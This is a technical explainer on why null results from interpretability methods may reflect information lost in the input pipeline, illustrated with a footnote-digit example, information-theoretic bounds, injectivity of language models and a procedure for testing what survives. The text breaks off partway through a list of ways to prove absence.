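# How input compression and tokenisation limit what interpretability methods can detect

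## Negative results and the path from raw data to the model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. An activation is the list it computes at one layer for one position in the input. Researchers search activations for traces of some property of the input, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the accent of a speaker, and often find none. A negative result of this kind, in which a method does not detect a property in a model, does not by itself show that the model does not represent the property.

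That conclusion can be wrong for a reason outside the model. Before a network processes text files, photographs or recordings, software cuts, shrinks and converts them, which loses some of the data. The input pipeline is every step between the raw data and the first vectors or token numbers the model computes on. If the pipeline deletes a property, no activation will contain it, however capable the model is.

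This matters in practice because people want to use negative results as assurances. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need methods for looking inside a model, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But it also lists inferring a property's absence from a low score as an inappropriate use of one of the most common such methods.

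### What it means for a method to find nothing

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) describe the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher collects the activation h at some layer for many labelled inputs and fits softmax(Wh + b), which turns weighted sums of the activation's entries into a probability for each label. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, W and b, and leaves the network unchanged. The result is null when the probe does no better than guessing on new inputs or, by a stricter standard, no better than a matching probe trained on random labels. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a null result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher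 took the activations.

Attribution methods score each input unit, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to a given output. Some compute a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the unit changed slightly; others mask the unit and record the effect. A negative result is a score near zero across the region of interest. Because the scores concern one output, this may mean only that the output did not depend on that region. The scores can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many gradient methods give a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor.

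With a sparse autoencoder the researcher need not choose a property in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of coefficients z, a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with weight λ, penalises the use of many directions. Researchers then label each direction, or feature, by inspecting the inputs that activate it. To find nothing is to find no feature that matches the property. Sharkey and colleagues offer several reasons why this happens: the model may divide up the world differently from the researcher, the dictionary may be too small, or its training data too narrow. Autoencoders trained on general text,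 for example, mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one. Rarity has the same effect. In a collection of bird photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) traces a failure to match the concept "purple underparts" to the scarcity of such birds. There is luck in it too, since a second training run from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features, as Barez and colleagues report.

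A causal intervention changes an activation while the model runs and records what happens to the output. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If patching a component from the first run into the second moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching does not reveal what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Another kind of intervention erases a property by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not establish that the model doesn't use the targeted information, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer by another route.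 If the pipeline has turned two different inputs into the same numbers, patching between them swaps identical activations and cannot have any effect.

### From file to first activation

Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models are a convenient example of the pipeline because the family covers text, images and sound, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) documents most of the steps.

A text file is a string of bytes, which software decodes into characters. Many pipelines then normalise the characters, replacing variants of a letter or symbol with one standard form; some also convert capitals to lower case. A tokeniser then splits the text into a sequence of units called tokens, typically keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. Gemma 4's tokeniser has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, preserves whitespace and splits numbers into single digits. The model uses each token's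 number to look up its embedding, a learned vector that represents the token at the first layer and is the first activation.

The pipeline decodes an image file into a grid of pixels, resizes it to fit a limit and divides it into patches. In most Gemma 4 models, a patch measures 16 by 16 pixels. A network called a vision encoder turns the patches into features for the language model. The model then averages the features in blocks of three by three, and each average becomes one image token. Users can cap the number of tokens per image at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. A connector usually links the encoder to the language model; its layers map the encoder's features into the language model's embedding space and often compress them. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder and sends raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication.

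An audio file stores sound as a series of pressure measurements, tens of thousands a second for ordinary music. The pipeline resamples them to a lower, fixed rate. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a report on a multimodal model from NVIDIA, reports using 16,000 samples a second on a single channel, which removes any difference between left and right. Most systems then compute a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and an audio encoder condenses it. Nemotron's encoder produces about 12.5 tokens per second of sound.

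Some systems add a quantiser, which replaces each continuous vector with the index of the nearest entry in a finite list called a codebook. Gemma 4 does not use one. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) receives sound as both continuous vectors and discrete codes.

The boundary between the pipeline and the model is partly a matter of convention. The simplest choice is to count a vision encoder as part of the model if it passes its features on directly, since researchers can probe its layers like any others. A network that produces discrete codes belongs to the pipeline, because the downstream model receives only the codes.

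### The digit in the footnote

Suppose a researcher scans several thousand A4 pages at 300 dots per inch. Each page has one footnote in seven-point type that contains a single digit, and all ten digits are equally common. The researcher gives each page to a vision-language model with a request to summarise it, and trains a linear probe to predict the digit from a middle layer's activation at the last token of the request. The probe is right one time in ten, which is no better than chance.

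The digit is about 20 pixels tall on the original scan and easy to read, but Gemma 4's resizing rule would shrink it. Each token covers 48 by 48 pixels, so the rule scales the page to that area times the token limit, then rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. With a limit of 280 tokens, a page of 2,480 by 3,508 pixels shrinks to 672 by 912, and the digit to a little over 5 pixels tall. With 1,120 tokens, the digit would be nearly 11 pixels tall. Nemotron's upper limit would leave it at about 12, if the software scaled the page to fill that limit.

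Five pixels is a borderline case. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read degraded text, found that most of the models it tested kept at least 90% character accuracy on clean digital text down to about 5 pixels, while GPT-4o stopped at 7.2. In photographs, accuracy began to fall at around 20 pixels. A scanned page lies somewhere between the two. So the size of the digit does not settle why the probe failed, and five explanations remain open:

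1. The input pipeline removed the digit before the model began to compute.
2. The digit reached the model, and the model lost it in its own layers.
3. The activations contain the digit in a form that the probe cannot read.
4. The digit is readable somewhere in the model, but the model does not use it.
5. Training never required the model to compute the digit.

Pipelines fairly often remove detail before it reaches the model. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured how small text can be before commercial services make it unreadable by shrinking the image. Anthropic's Sonnet could read 4.2-pixel text on a 1,024-pixel canvas but needed 12.0-pixel text on an 8,000-pixel canvas, which the service shrinks more. If the footnote was lost this way, a better probe won't help. The fix is to raise the token limit, or to crop the footnote and submit it enlarged.

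Poor performance on a small image does not prove that shrinking it removed the information the model needed. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models could identify font sizes and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to the chance level of 25% when the image shrank to a quarter of its original scale. Accuracy also fell to chance when the image doubled in scale, although enlargement by itself deletes no information.

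The Gemma 4 results support the same conclusion. On InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics, cutting the token limit from 1,120 to 280 lowered the 31-billion-parameter model's score from 92.0 to 82.8 and the encoder-free 12-billion model's score from 88.4 to 58.7. If both models resize images the same way, they received the same pixels, so the smaller model's extra loss must have arisen after the resizing. *Know When to Zoom* reports a similar case in Alibaba's Qwen. The smallest text the model could read grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across canvases that its host did not shrink.

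When a model loses the digit in its own layers, the researcher can look for where the loss occurs by probing each layer in turn, starting at the vision encoder. Fixing the loss then means changing the encoder, the connector or their training. Information can also be lost at the final step, when a language model computes the scores from which it picks its next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of the information in the hidden layers survives into those scores.

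Alain and Bengio illustrate unreadable information with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person couldn't recognise the lion from it. When they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top of the network, though no layer can add information about the image. Part of the high error at the input came from the probe design. To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each channel over the whole picture, which left the input probe with only three numbers per photograph. Averaging over an entire page would similarly obscure a footnote.

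*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly a model can rely on features that are hard to detect in its representations. In one example, a small network learned to classify an easy and a hard feature of its input, both perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, so a method that looks for the largest patterns would miss the hard feature. A linear probe would find it, since the network's own final step is linear. A more extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. A system built that way would use a feature at every step, but no ordinary probe could detect it. Nobody expects trained networks to go that far, and Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is generally too slow for many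 practical uses. Still, the example shows that a probe's failure to find a feature does not prove the feature is absent. A more powerful probe might find it, but a sufficiently complex probe may compute the feature itself instead of reading it from the model's representations.

The chance score is compatible with "readable but unused" if the probe is in the wrong place. The digit may be readable in the activations over the footnote but not copied to the last token of a request for a summary, because the summary doesn't need it. Moving the probe to the footnote, or asking about the footnote, would test this explanation.

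Models also neglect small text even when they need it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions that it could answer correctly from plain text. With characters 15 pixels high, the model recognised 86% of the text in the images but answered only 64% of the questions correctly. Given its own transcript, it answered 79% correctly. Larger versions recognised more text, but the gap between recognising and answering did not close. Having the model transcribe the page first helps with this fault, but it would not recover a digit that the pipeline had deleted.

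The remaining explanation is that training never required the digit. This can be true alongside the other explanations, because it gives a cause and they give a location. Alain and Bengio observe that training pushes a classifier's last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that any separability further down "happens only as a by-product". There is even less reason to expect it for a property that no training task rewards. Most Gemma 4 models also keep their vision encoders frozen during pre-training, so if an encoder discards fine print, the language model can't correct this at that stage. To test this explanation, the researcher would have to train the model on a task that depends on footnotes and probe again.

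Only some of these explanations concern the model itself. If the pipeline removed the digit, the probe would have scored the same on any model behind that pipeline, so the score is not evidence about this one. If the probe could not read the form in which the digit was stored, the score reflects a limit of the probe. Loss in the layers and disuse are facts about the model, and an auditor can properly report them. However, if the model does not use the digit because training never required it, the result is evidence of what the model learned, not of what it could learn. It makes sense to examine the pipeline first because, by the data-processing inequality, no later layer can restore what an earlier step deleted. Tests of what survives the pipeline also do not require access to the model's internals.

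## What information theory proves and what it leaves open

No later layer can restore what the pipeline deleted. This is a theorem, and its proof is only a few lines long. Let Y be the property (the digit, in the footnote example), X the raw input (the scan), M the model input (the shrunken page) and A the activation that the researcher probes. The pipeline computes M from X, and the model computes A from M.

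The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a digit has about 3.3 bits when all ten are equally likely. H(Y|M) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once M is known. The mutual information I(Y;M) = H(Y) − H(Y|M) is the amount by which knowing M reduces the uncertainty.

### The data-processing inequality

The theorem, known as the data-processing inequality, is

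I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;X)

To prove the left half, split the information that M and A jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y;M) + I(Y;A|M) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;M|A)

The term I(Y;A|M) is the information A adds about Y for an observer who already knows M. The model computes A from M alone, so this term is zero. Hence I(Y;A) = I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|A), and because the subtracted term cannot be negative, I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;M). The right half follows the same way with X in place of M and M in place of A.

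The two sides are equal exactly when I(Y;M|A) = 0, meaning that M contains no information about Y beyond what A contains. An invertible step meets this condition for every property. A step that discards a lot of data can still meet it for a particular property. For example, cropping the blank margins of a page removes many pixels but no information about the footnote.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies the inequality to the chain from the desired answer through the prompt and the model's internal representation to its output. This limits reliability to the share of the answer's uncertainty that the prompt can resolve, whatever the model's architecture or scale. The proof assumes that the model has access to the case only through its input, and this assumption can fail in practice. A file name in the prompt may reveal the property, or a tool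 may let the model crop the original image and look again. Majumdar treats retrieval and tool use as additions to the input, which raise the limit. The inequality then holds for the enlarged input, so researchers should list everything that reaches the model before concluding that the pipeline has deleted information.

### Collisions and the best possible accuracy

Experiments usually report accuracy, which is limited by collisions, where different texts become the same model input. For example, a pipeline that converts text to lower case gives the model the same input for "Polish" and "polish". The model then computes the same activations for both, so any probe, feature or attribution score built on those activations is also the same. If the correct labels differ, every method gets at least one of the two wrong, however complex it is and however much data it has. If the labels agree, as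 they do when a probe predicts the number of letters, the collision does not reduce accuracy.

Suppose that a dataset has two equally common labels and that the pipeline merges 30% of the cases, so that each merged model input stands for either label equally often. The other 70% stay distinct. The best decoder gets all of the distinct cases right and half of the merged ones:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

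The input ceiling is the best accuracy that any decoder could reach from the model input alone. The best decoder picks the most common label for each model input m, so the ceiling is Σ p(m) · max p(y|m), where the sum runs over model inputs and the maximum over labels y. The ceiling therefore depends on how labels are split among cases that are merged into the same input. If 70% of cases could be labelled with certainty and the other 30% fell into merged groups in which 80% of cases shared a label, the ceiling would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94.

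In the balanced example, collisions lower the maximum score by only 0.15, to 0.85. A probe that scores 0.84 has therefore extracted nearly all the available information, while one that scores 0.5 has failed for some other reason. Collisions in a pipeline can explain a null result only if they are frequent enough to lower the maximum score to chance.

Sometimes a researcher cannot count collisions but can estimate how much information gets through. Fano's inequality converts such an estimate into a bound on the error rate e:

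H(Y|M) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

where K is the number of labels and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With two labels the last term vanishes. In the example, the distinct cases leave no uncertainty and the merged ones leave one bit each, so H(Y|M) = 0.3. Solving h(e) ≥ 0.3 gives an error of at least about 0.05, against a true minimum of 0.15.

Fano's bound is looser because it has to hold even when the 0.3 bits are spread in the most favourable way, as a slight doubt of about 5% in every case. In the example they are spread in the least favourable way, with total doubt about 30% of the cases and none about the rest. With two labels, the minimum error is at most half of H(Y|M), which is 0.15 here. An estimate of 0.3 missing bits therefore means that the best achievable accuracy is between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the pattern of collisions.

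The gap can be much wider with more labels. If a quantiser had only one bit to record the footnote digit, it would have two codes for ten digits, and no decoder could exceed an accuracy of 0.2. Fano's inequality would allow an accuracy of up to 0.58 for the same bit. Counting the codes gives a tighter limit, so it is the better method where it is possible.

### Usable information

Probe scores often rise from layer to layer, as they did in ResNet-50, although the mutual information can only fall or stay level. This is possible because mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Such an observer could recognise a lion from the hexadecimal code of its image.

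*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces this unlimited observer with a chosen family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best member of the family:

H_V(Y|A) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(A)(Y)]

where f(A)(Y) is the probability that the decoder f, given A, assigns to the correct label. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction

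I_V(A→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|A)

where H_V(Y) is the loss of the best decoder that receives no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Usable information can be lower than mutual information, as a two-bit example shows. Suppose an activation holds two independent random bits, a and b, and Y is 1 when they differ. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information is one bit. But the usable information for linear probes is zero. Neither bit alone is correlated with Y, so no linear classifier can get its average loss below one bit, the loss from assigning each label a probability of one half. A linear rule can label three of the four combinations correctly, but its loss on the fourth outweighs the gain. If the next layer adds the product ab to the activation, Y becomes a weighted sum, a + b − 2ab, and the usable information rises to one bit. The layer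 has made Y easier to read without adding information about the input. *Data Checklist* (2024) stresses that such an increase does not violate the data-processing inequality.

The input ceiling also applies to usable information. As long as V includes decoders that ignore the activation and predict the overall label frequencies, I_V(A→Y) is at most I(Y;A), which is at most I(Y;M). Later layers can raise a probe's score towards the ceiling that the pipeline sets, but not above it.

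Measurements that depend on a decoder need care even when there are no labels. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained decoders to reconstruct the patches that each layer of nine image classifiers received from that layer's output. In seven of the classifiers, a linear decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only filters wider than one pixel. Wider decoders recovered more wherever a layer was a bottleneck, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. The measure also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, so a reconstruction could score well even if it had lost a digit printed in seven-point type.

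### The dispute over what probes measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that probing is a way of estimating mutual information. A probe's average loss is never below the true H(Y|A), so subtracting that loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(Y;A). The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is, which contradicts the common advice to keep probes simple.

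The argument has an awkward consequence. Suppose that a language model gives every sentence different activations. It is then possible in principle to invert the model, and the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(Y;sentence) ≥ I(Y;activations) ≥ I(Y;sentence)

The activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and the researcher knows this before running any experiment. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and argue that a perfect probe would give insight into language but not into the representation. They call for a rigorous definition of how easy a property is to extract.

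Their own experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about a word's part of speech than fastText's vectors, but the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by about 4% of the total entropy in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes to finite data.

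Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build that difficulty into the definition. They replace the ideal observer with an agent that starts from prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples and then makes predictions. Their Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in the agent's average loss when it also receives the activation. It can be negative. For example, an agent that has seen no data might give a probability of 2/3 to two independent fair coins matching. Its average loss when predicting the second coin is 1 bit without seeing the first and 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The data-processing inequality does not hold for such agents. As N grows, their information approaches the true mutual information if the true distribution is among the beliefs they can hold, and V-information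 if it is not. With very few examples, BERT's activations made less information available than a simple table of label frequencies did, so a null result from a small labelled set may reflect the size of the set.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same inequality, that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. A system that assigned every sentence its own arbitrary integer would preserve all the mutual information without analysing the grammar. They prefer V-information and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property.

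Hewitt and colleagues also identify a way that probing produces false negatives. Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as the word's embedding, from the score of a deeper layer. A layer that holds only what the embedding lacks, such as the part of speech of ambiguous words, can then score below the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline together with the activation and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. Under the ordinary comparison, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. Their method showed that only the part already available in the embedding decays.

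The two positions suit negative results at different points in the chain. At the model input, the question is whether any decoder could succeed, so the strongest available decoder is the right one to use, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. Inside the model, a decoder strong enough to do the model's computation itself proves little, so it makes more sense to fix the decoder family V in advance and report the result for that family only.

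### Injective language models

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences get different activations. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it and underlie most chatbots. Two different token sequences produce different activations at their last token with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

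The proof uses the fact that each component of the network is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its power series. Take two different sequences, s and s′, and let d(θ) be the squared distance between their last activations when the weights are θ. Since d is also real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in. A single choice of weights with d(θ) > 0 rules out the first case. If the sequences differ in their last token, we can choose weights that reduce the last activation to that token's embedding and position. If they differ only earlier, we can choose weights that make one attention head copy the first mismatched token to the last position. There are finitely many sequences up to a maximum length, so the set of weights that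 give any two of them the same last activation also has measure zero.

After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie in the exceptional set, where collisions occur, is still zero. This is because each step of gradient descent is analytic. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a negligible set it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Someone could still create a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

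Nikolaou and colleagues searched six language models for collisions, using 100,000 prompts and about five billion pairs, and found none. They counted two prompts as colliding if their activations were less than a millionth apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations in each of two smaller models, appended each token in the vocabulary to them, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

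The SIPIT algorithm uses this result to recover the text from a model's activations. Because an activation at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, SIPIT can recover the tokens from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on the tokens already recovered plus a candidate for the next one, and tries candidates until the computed activation matches the observed one. Recovering T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and usually far fewer because gradients guide the search. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates at random took more than an hour.

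### How far the theorem reaches

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct for the token sequence. If the map from M to A is injective, then I(Y;A) = I(Y;M) for every property Y, and in a text model with exact arithmetic, all loss of mutual information happens before the first embedding. The claim that a model lost a property in its own layers can then only mean that the layers made the property unusable for some family of decoders, since A still contains all the information about it that M did.

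The theorem does not cover the steps that produce the tokens. If a pipeline converts the text to lower case before tokenising it, SIPIT will recover the lower-case tokens exactly, but not the original capitalisation.

The proof also does not cover images or sound. It compares a finite set of token sequences, whereas a vision encoder outputs continuous vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues leave multimodal models as an open problem. A patch embedding may even have a null space, which is a set of pixel changes that it maps to zero.

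The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 entries in each activation. At 16 bits per entry, an activation can take at most 2 to the power of 65,536 values. There are more token sequences than that once the length passes about 3,900, so some of them must share a last activation, though nearly all such sequences would be gibberish. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, had already proved that certain distinct sequences produce last activations that are arbitrarily close, a problem that low-precision formats make worse. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that any two activations differ, but not that they differ by much.

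The width of the gap determines how much activations can be rounded before two of them collide. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and shows that if the closest pair in a set of activations is a distance m apart, shifting each activation by less than m/2 cannot cause a collision. Among prompts drawn from about 100,000 texts, rounding the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to 8 bits produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used one scale for a whole layer, so a better scheme might produce fewer collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights, rather than the activations, to 4 bits.

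Work from 2026 mostly accepts the theorem and examines how useful it is in practice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from activations to a model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about finite precision. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that recovery has a single correct answer and that the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from the full trajectory of clean activations, but none after adding one kind of noise.

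*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) contrasts most sharply with SIPIT. Badger froze several language models and trained decoders to rebuild the input from the last token's final activation alone. With 512-token inputs, the decoders identified 5.3% of the tokens for a one-billion-parameter Llama and 5.6% for a small Qwen model. With 16-token inputs, they identified about 35% for both. In a separate comparison on small transformers, next-token training raised the share of tokens identified only from 4.67% to 5.01%. The same method recovered far more from models that Badger had trained to reproduce their input, so weak decoders do not fully explain the low recovery.

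SIPIT's perfect score is consistent with these low ones because SIPIT uses the activations at every position and runs the model itself to check each guess, while Badger's decoders had only one vector and had to learn the inversion from data. A linear probe on the last token is even more limited. Injectivity does not guarantee that the probe will succeed. Injectivity is also not evidence of learning, because the theorem already holds for a network with random weights.

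### Information about the input and knowledge in the weights

All of these bounds apply to what the model can take from a particular input, such as a page or a recording. They do not limit what it learned in training. As Badger notes, what the model learned in training is stored in its weights, whereas what it takes from a given input is in its activations.

A model that has learned geography can supply the country for "Paris", even though the name does not state it, because the token identifies the city and the weights store which country that city is in. This is consistent with the inequality, because the token determines the country, so H(Y|M) was zero from the start. Likewise, the token number determines a token's spelling even though it does not display the letters. But once the pipeline has converted the text to lower case, a model, however much it knows, can only guess from context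 whether a particular writer typed a capital letter.

The input ceiling includes guesses made from context, because its ideal decoder uses how often each label occurs with each model input. Suppose that a journal prints the same footnote on the first page of every article. A model that has learned this footnote could infer a digit in it even when the digit is illegible, and a probe might then find the digit. The pipeline has deleted the digit's image, but the rest of the page still carries information about it. If the researcher prints random digits in the footnotes instead, the rest of the page no longer helps to predict them, and the ceiling falls to what the digit's own pixels can support.

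The data-processing inequality is little guide to how much knowledge a model's weights can hold. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned only from the rules of its games and from playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so classical information theory assigns the trained network almost no information, yet the network plays at a superhuman level. The paper proposes epiplexity as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase epiplexity.

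When a probe finds nothing, an auditor therefore has to distinguish between information missing from the input and a concept missing from the model. If an audio pipeline removes every trace of a speaker's accent, no probe will recover the accent from that recording. The model may still have learned a great deal about accents from text, and the same network could contain a feature that responds to written descriptions of them.

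## How to test whether a property survives the input pipeline

To test whether a property survives the input pipeline, the researcher first records what the pipeline does. The researcher then converts the model input back into the original format, searches for collisions (different raw inputs that produce the same model input), and trains a decoder to recover the property from the model input. To interpret the decoder's score, the researcher compares it with the same decoder's score on the raw data and with the probe's score on the activations. This order is useful because the early steps take little effort and sometimes answer the question.

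### The procedure

The record of the pipeline should let someone else reproduce the model input exactly. It should include the software versions, the resizing filter, the order of cropping and resizing, the padding, the token limit and any shrinking that a hosted service does before the model runs. The model's name alone is not enough to work out how tall a character was when it reached the model, because one model can resize pages in several ways. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025), for example, describes a model that transcribes images of pages and has four basic modes. Tiny and Small stretch the page to a square of 512 or 640 pixels a side and produce 64 or 100 vision tokens. Base and Large keep the page's proportions and pad it to a square of 1,024 or 1,280 pixels a side, for 256 or 400 tokens. For an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, Tiny mode shrinks heights by a factor of 6.9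 but widths by only 4.8. Base mode keeps the letters in proportion but uses about 75 of its 256 tokens for padding.

The next test is a round trip, in which the researcher converts the model's input back into text, an image or sound. For text, they turn the token numbers back into a string and compare it with the original byte by byte. For an image, they save the pixel values given to the model as a picture and look at it. For audio codes, they use the codec's own decoder to recover the sound. If the round trip returns the original exactly, every property survived. An inexact result is less informative, because the changes may not affect the property. But if a person can read the digit in the saved picture, the digit survived.

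To search for collisions, the researcher makes minimal pairs, which are raw inputs that differ only in the property, such as the same page with a 3 or an 8 in its footnote. The researcher runs both through the pipeline and compares the resulting model inputs element by element. If they are identical, the two pages collide. If they differ, some trace of the change got through on that page, but a decoder may still be unable to recover the property, because it has only one member of the pair and a smudged 3 on one page may look just like an 8 on another.

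The test has to check whether two inputs have identical encodings, not just similar ones. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images that look different but are encoded alike by CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match pictures with captions. It selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings and below 0.6 in those of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. These pairs are good candidates for collisions, but a similarity above 0.95 does not make two embeddings identical. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, so a decoder could still separate them.

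The researcher should use the strongest decoder they can build. For the footnote, that means a deep network trained on thousands of labelled crops, rather than a linear probe on the whole page. The property should also vary independently of everything else in the input. This is easiest to arrange if the researcher makes the inputs, for example by printing random digits.

Training the same decoder on the raw data checks that the labels are right and that the decoder can learn the task. If it fails there, its failure on the model input tells the researcher nothing about the pipeline. The researcher can enlarge the shrunken crops to their original size so that the same network fits both, since enlargement adds no information. The researcher should also score the probe on the same test cases. If both decoders do well and the probe does badly, the model or the probe is at fault. If the decoder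 does well only on the raw data, the pipeline is probably at fault.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

If a decoder recovers the property on new cases without help from context, the property is present in the model input. A failed decoder is only grounds for suspecting that the pipeline removed the property, because it may have failed for the same reasons as the probe.

Two decoders can score very differently on the same input. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a document reader, one of which also learned to reconstruct the pixels of its training pages. They tested both on the same pages of randomly shuffled characters. At a resolution of 448 pixels, the version with reconstruction training read 72.1% correctly, compared with 55.4% for the version without it. Much of what the weaker version missed was therefore still readable in the input.

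In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found an even simpler way to recover text that a model had failed to read. They gave DeepSeek-OCR pages with more and more text. Errors stayed near zero at first, then varied widely between pages of the same length, then jumped to more than 0.6 edits per character. For pages in the unstable middle range, they shifted the image by a few pixels at a time, up to the width of one patch, and kept the best result. The error fell below 0.05 for nearly all of the pages that the model had read badly. Keeping the best of many attempts overstates a decoder's accuracy, but chance alone could not produce an accurate transcription of thousands of characters. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the text was "not lost but rather inaccessible", because the patch boundaries had cut through the characters in unfavourable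 places.

Shifting did not help with the longest pages. To test whether the characters had become too small, Zhuang and colleagues pasted short and long texts onto canvases of the same size, so that shrinking left the characters equally large in both. The model still read the short texts much better, which rules out character size as the main cause. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the capacity of the vision tokens, but their experiment shows only that one trained system failed. DeepSeek-OCR's compressor outputs 1,024 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, 256 tokens can hold about 4.2 million bits, while 15,000 characters need only 120,000 bits at a full byte each, so the limit they found comes from what this encoder and decoder learned to do.

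To prove absence, a researcher needs an argument that holds for every decoder. There are four common kinds.

- **An exact collision.** This proves the loss for the two inputs that collide. For a whole dataset, the researcher also has to show that the input ceiling is at chance.
- **A rank argument.** A linear step that turns a list of numbers into a shorter list maps some changes to zero. Mixing a stereo recording down to the average of its two channels, for instance, gives the same result whether a voice came from the left speaker or the right. The researcher must show that the versions of the property differ only in ways that the step removes. A low rank is not enough by itself.
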